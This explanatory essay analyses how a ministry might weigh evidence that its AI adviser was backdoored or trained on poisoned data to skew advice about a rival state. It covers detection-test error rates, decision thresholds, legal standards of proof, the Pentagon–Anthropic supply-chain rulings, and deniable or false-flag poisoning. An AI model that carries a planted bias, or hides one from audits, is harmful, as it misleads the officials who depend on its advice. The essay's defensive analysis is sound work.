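| Share of models sabotaged | After replay | After replay and comparison (factor of 10) | After replay and comparison (factor of 3) | After replay, comparison (factor of 10) and the training record |
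|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.6% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 6% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 67% | 38% | 99.5% |

All these inputs are invented, and researchers have measured few of the error rates that would replace them. Microsoft's scanner, for example, caught 88% of the backdoors in its first task, but the test included only 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. We can therefore count on a likelihood ratio of only about 4 (0.88 / 0.21). To support a ratio of 20, the scanner would have to be tested on about 67 clean models without a false alarm, and a ratio of 100 would take about 340.

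The calculation also covers only whether somebody planted the lean, not who did it. If sabotage is 95% likely, and there is a 60% chance that R was behind any sabotage, the chance that R did it is 57%.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Whether 17% is enough depends on what the ministry plans to do. Let p be the probability of sabotage, F the cost of a false alarm (acting when there was no sabotage) and M the cost of a miss (failing to act when there was). Then:

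expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not acting = p × M

Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. Once the ministry has withdrawn the model, barring the supplier protects it only from the supplier's other products, and accusing R in public may prevent very little. In the table, one unit is the cost of a few weeks without the model:

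| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | What has to be this probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 1 | 99 | 1% | Somebody sabotaged this model |
| Bar the supplier | 30 | 20 | 60% | The supplier's other products are unsafe too |
| Publicly accuse R | 190 | 10 | 95% | R planted the lean |

With these costs, the replay result alone would justify withdrawing the model, but even the training record might not justify barring the supplier. If there is a 50% chance that any sabotage also reached the supplier's other products, the probability that those products were sabotaged is about 48%. The case against R, at 57%, is far below the probability required.

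The ministry may not need proof of sabotage to withdraw the model. If the replays have shown that the model gives skewed advice about R, the ministry has a good reason to stop using it in frontier crises, whether an enemy tampered with it or its training data contained too many gloomy articles. The cause matters much more when the ministry wants to punish somebody or work out what else they have done.

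If the ministry required 95% confidence before taking any action, it would keep taking advice from a model that was 86% likely to be sabotaged. Varying the standard with the costs of error avoids this, but somebody has to estimate those costs, and an official who already wants to accuse R can make almost any evidence sufficient by exaggerating the cost of a miss. Quiet precautions also tend to leak, and a headline about the ministry dropping a model over fears of sabotage would do much of the damage of an accusation. The ministry could limit both problems by writing down its cost estimates before it sees the test results, and by describing a withdrawal as a response to unreliable advice.

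### Standards already in use

Courts settled on standards of proof long before anyone wrote the threshold formula, but some judges have justified them with similar reasoning. In most American civil cases, the side making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court reasoned that a mistaken civil verdict is generally as bad for one side as for the other, but convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Courts don't give reasonable doubt a number, but the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

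English civil law is closer to a fixed standard. In *In re B* (2008), a child protection case, the House of Lords held that the civil standard stays the same however serious the allegation or its consequences. Judges may still consider how common the alleged conduct is. For example, an animal seen in a London park is probably a dog, but near an open lion enclosure it may well be a lion. In the ministry's case, the prior probability of 1 in 1,000 represents how common the alleged conduct is.

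Charges against states need stronger proof. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. The ministry's evidence would fall far short of that standard, though secretly skewing a model's advice might not count as that grave.

American intelligence analysts have rules for expressing doubt, but no threshold for action. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) gives each phrase about likelihood a probability range. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts separately state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on things like the quality of their sources, and they may not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. The ministry's analysts could write that sabotage is very unlikely, and then,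 in a new sentence, that they have low confidence in this because nobody has measured the tests' error rates.

The separation would be useful here because a minister might otherwise take 17% for a precise measurement. But the phrases can hide differences that matter for a decision. Both 6% and 17% count as "very unlikely", and 2% counts as "almost no chance" even though it is above the threshold for withdrawing the model.

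In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells forensic scientists to report how strongly their findings support one explanation over another, and to leave the probability of guilt to the court. On its example scale, the ministry's combined ratio of 200 counts as "moderately strong support", and a ratio of 60 as "moderate support". Yet the probability of sabotage is only 17% in the first case and 6% in the second, because sabotage was so rare to begin with. Reading "moderately strong support for sabotage" as "sabotage is fairly likely" is known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

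In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal ruled against calculating likelihood ratios for shoe marks from uncertain figures on how common each kind of shoe was. Many forensic statisticians disagreed, arguing that an expert who avoids numbers still has to judge how common the shoe is, only less openly. The ministry has the same choice. Its numbers are worse than the ones for shoes, but they make it clear how heavily the answer depends on whether the comparison adds a factor of 3 or 10.

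The closest precedent for accusing R is the public accusations made over cyberattacks. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) argues that attribution is a matter of degree and that its quality depends on the time, skill and resources a government puts in. It divides the work into a tactical part (how the attack happened), an operational part (what the attackers did and planned) and a strategic part (who was responsible and why). Replays, trigger searches and comparisons mostly help with the tactical part. The operational and strategic parts would need evidence from outside the model, such as intercepted messages or payments.

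Governments have since made some accusations in stages. On 5 January 2021, American agencies said the hackers who had broken into government networks through SolarWinds software were "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April, the White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and said that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in that conclusion.

How much evidence a government should publish is still disputed. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations. The US State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence. If the ministry published its evidence, it might reveal how it tests its models, which would help the next attacker.

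### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon acted without proof of sabotage when it designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The government based its case on what Anthropic had openly built into Claude and what it might do in future, not on evidence that anyone had covertly skewed Claude's advice.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

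Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the four-page memo that gave the government's reasons. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

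The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could control a model after deployment. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or see what staff typed. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting this. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she held that it did not cover Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms.

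Lin's strongest point against the argument from precaution was that it applied equally to other companies. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and many defence suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government's remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic due process.

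Fortune (2026) reports that at a July hearing the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not properly evaluate them. Failed audits such as Lamerton and Roger's give that worry some support. But Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each Claude model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias.

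She also found fault with how the Pentagon had reached its decision. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close here". The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, which the law required the Pentagon to consider.

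The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

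The majority accepted that a company's ability to influence its own model can be a security risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority concluded the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

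The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a serious argument for precaution, because a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation can get people killed, whatever its developer intended.

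In April, when the same court refused to suspend the designation during the case, it had compared the harms on each side, much as the threshold formula does. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court weighed this against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict.

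Anthropic disputes that balance. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government unhappy with a model can simply choose not to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The majority reasoned that ending the contract over the same stated security concerns would have been equally stigmatising, and it accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

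Anthropic also objects that the government changed its theory. In a filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, it says the Pentagon fell back on a fear that the company would secretly build limits into a future model and that tests might not catch them. Anthropic could hardly disprove that fear, since no supplier can show that it will never do something undetectable.

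Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review gives the more everyday example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

The rulings interpret different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. But the rulings disagree about retaliation, a claim the D.C. Circuit majority rejected because it found that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's advocacy, had led to the designation.

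The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation the court upheld remains in force. The other designation is under a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

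If the ministry's country had a law like the one in the Washington case, the ministry might be able to bar its supplier without proving sabotage. It would then have shown only that the supplier could affect the model, which is true of every supplier. It should not present this as evidence that the supplier, or R, had done anything to the advice.

### Skew that an attacker can deny

An attacker who copies a common bias can plausibly deny having planted it. Suppose half of unsabotaged models lean as much as the ministry's does. Even if every sabotaged model leans that way, the likelihood ratio is only 2, which raises the probability of sabotage from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500.

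A slant in tone or emphasis is even easier to deny. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) describes a test that gave models structurally identical prompts about left-wing and right-wing topics. It measured whether their tone was consistent and whether they engaged with both sides in equal depth. None of the leading models tested, including GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude, scored well on both measures. So a supplier accused of slanting its model's advice could truthfully answer that its competitors' models are slanted too.

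Under a fixed high standard, such an attacker would never face consequences, and the ministry would keep receiving the skewed advice. The ministry can do better by treating the skew as a defect, which requires no accusation. It could get a second recommendation from another model, have analysts write down their own view before reading the model's advice, or stop using the model for questions about R.

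Deniability also creates problems for innocent suppliers. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety argue that attackers may have significant advantages in subverting AI systems, partly because poisoned training data is hard to detect. If nobody can rule out sabotage, R might not need to carry it out, because a rumour that it had poisoned the ministry's model could be enough to make the ministry abandon a good adviser.

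The people who judge the evidence may have a stake in the result. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the American agencies best placed to test government models all belong to the executive branch, which has the means and possibly the motive to secretly make a model loyal to one of its officials. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. The ministry could likewise ask a body outside its chain of command to review the tests, especially if a senior official might benefit from the skewed advice.

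### Evidence planted to frame somebody

Planting a lean in a model's advice is an unusually easy way to frame a state. Anyone who can train a model to favour R can make R look guilty, because the model's behaviour is the only evidence pointing to R. A third state, T, might do this to turn the ministry against R, and it would want the ministry to find the lean.

Hackers have planted false evidence of this kind. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one apparent sign of Lazarus's work, a record of the tools used to build the program, because the record did not match the program's code. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the attack.

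Evidence that seems to implicate R can therefore make R less likely to be responsible. Suppose the ministry initially thinks R is eight times as likely as T to have planted the lean. It then finds comments in R's language in the files that generated the poisoned articles. If a careful R would leave such comments 10% of the time, and T would plant them 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/8, and the two states are now equally likely to be responsible.

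The same comments would be stronger evidence against a less careful R, so the result depends on how competent the ministry thinks R's agents are. Evidence that T would find hard to forge is more useful, such as payments that several banks recorded independently or an intercepted conversation from before the attack. The ministry should also ask how it came to find the lean. An anonymous tip that named both the trigger and the beneficiary would be suspicious, because it may have come from the attacker.

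### Accusing a state during a crisis

R's troops are at the frontier, so this may be the worst time for the ministry to consider an accusation. Its investigators have had days instead of months, and R might use a public charge of sabotage as a pretext for war. If the crisis raised the harm from a false accusation from 190 units to 1,990 and the harm from staying silent remained 10, the threshold would rise from 95% to 99.5%.

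An accusation is also hard to take back, and further tests may resolve some of the doubt in a few weeks. The ministry therefore gains by waiting to accuse anyone, unless silence would allow immediate harm. It can withdraw the model now, preserve the logs and the exact version, warn allies who use the same model, and raise the matter with R in private if necessary. Waiting is riskier if the same skew is still affecting decisions elsewhere, but a confidential warning to the other users can usually address that risk without naming a culprit.

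The ministry also has to avoid overcorrecting. A government that discovers its model has been leaning towards standing down might decide it should fight, which may be what T wanted. But even if sabotage caused the whole gap between R and S, about two-thirds of the model's recommendations to stand down against R would have appeared without it. Proof of tampering would be a reason to reconsider the decision without the model's advice, but standing down could still be the right choice.
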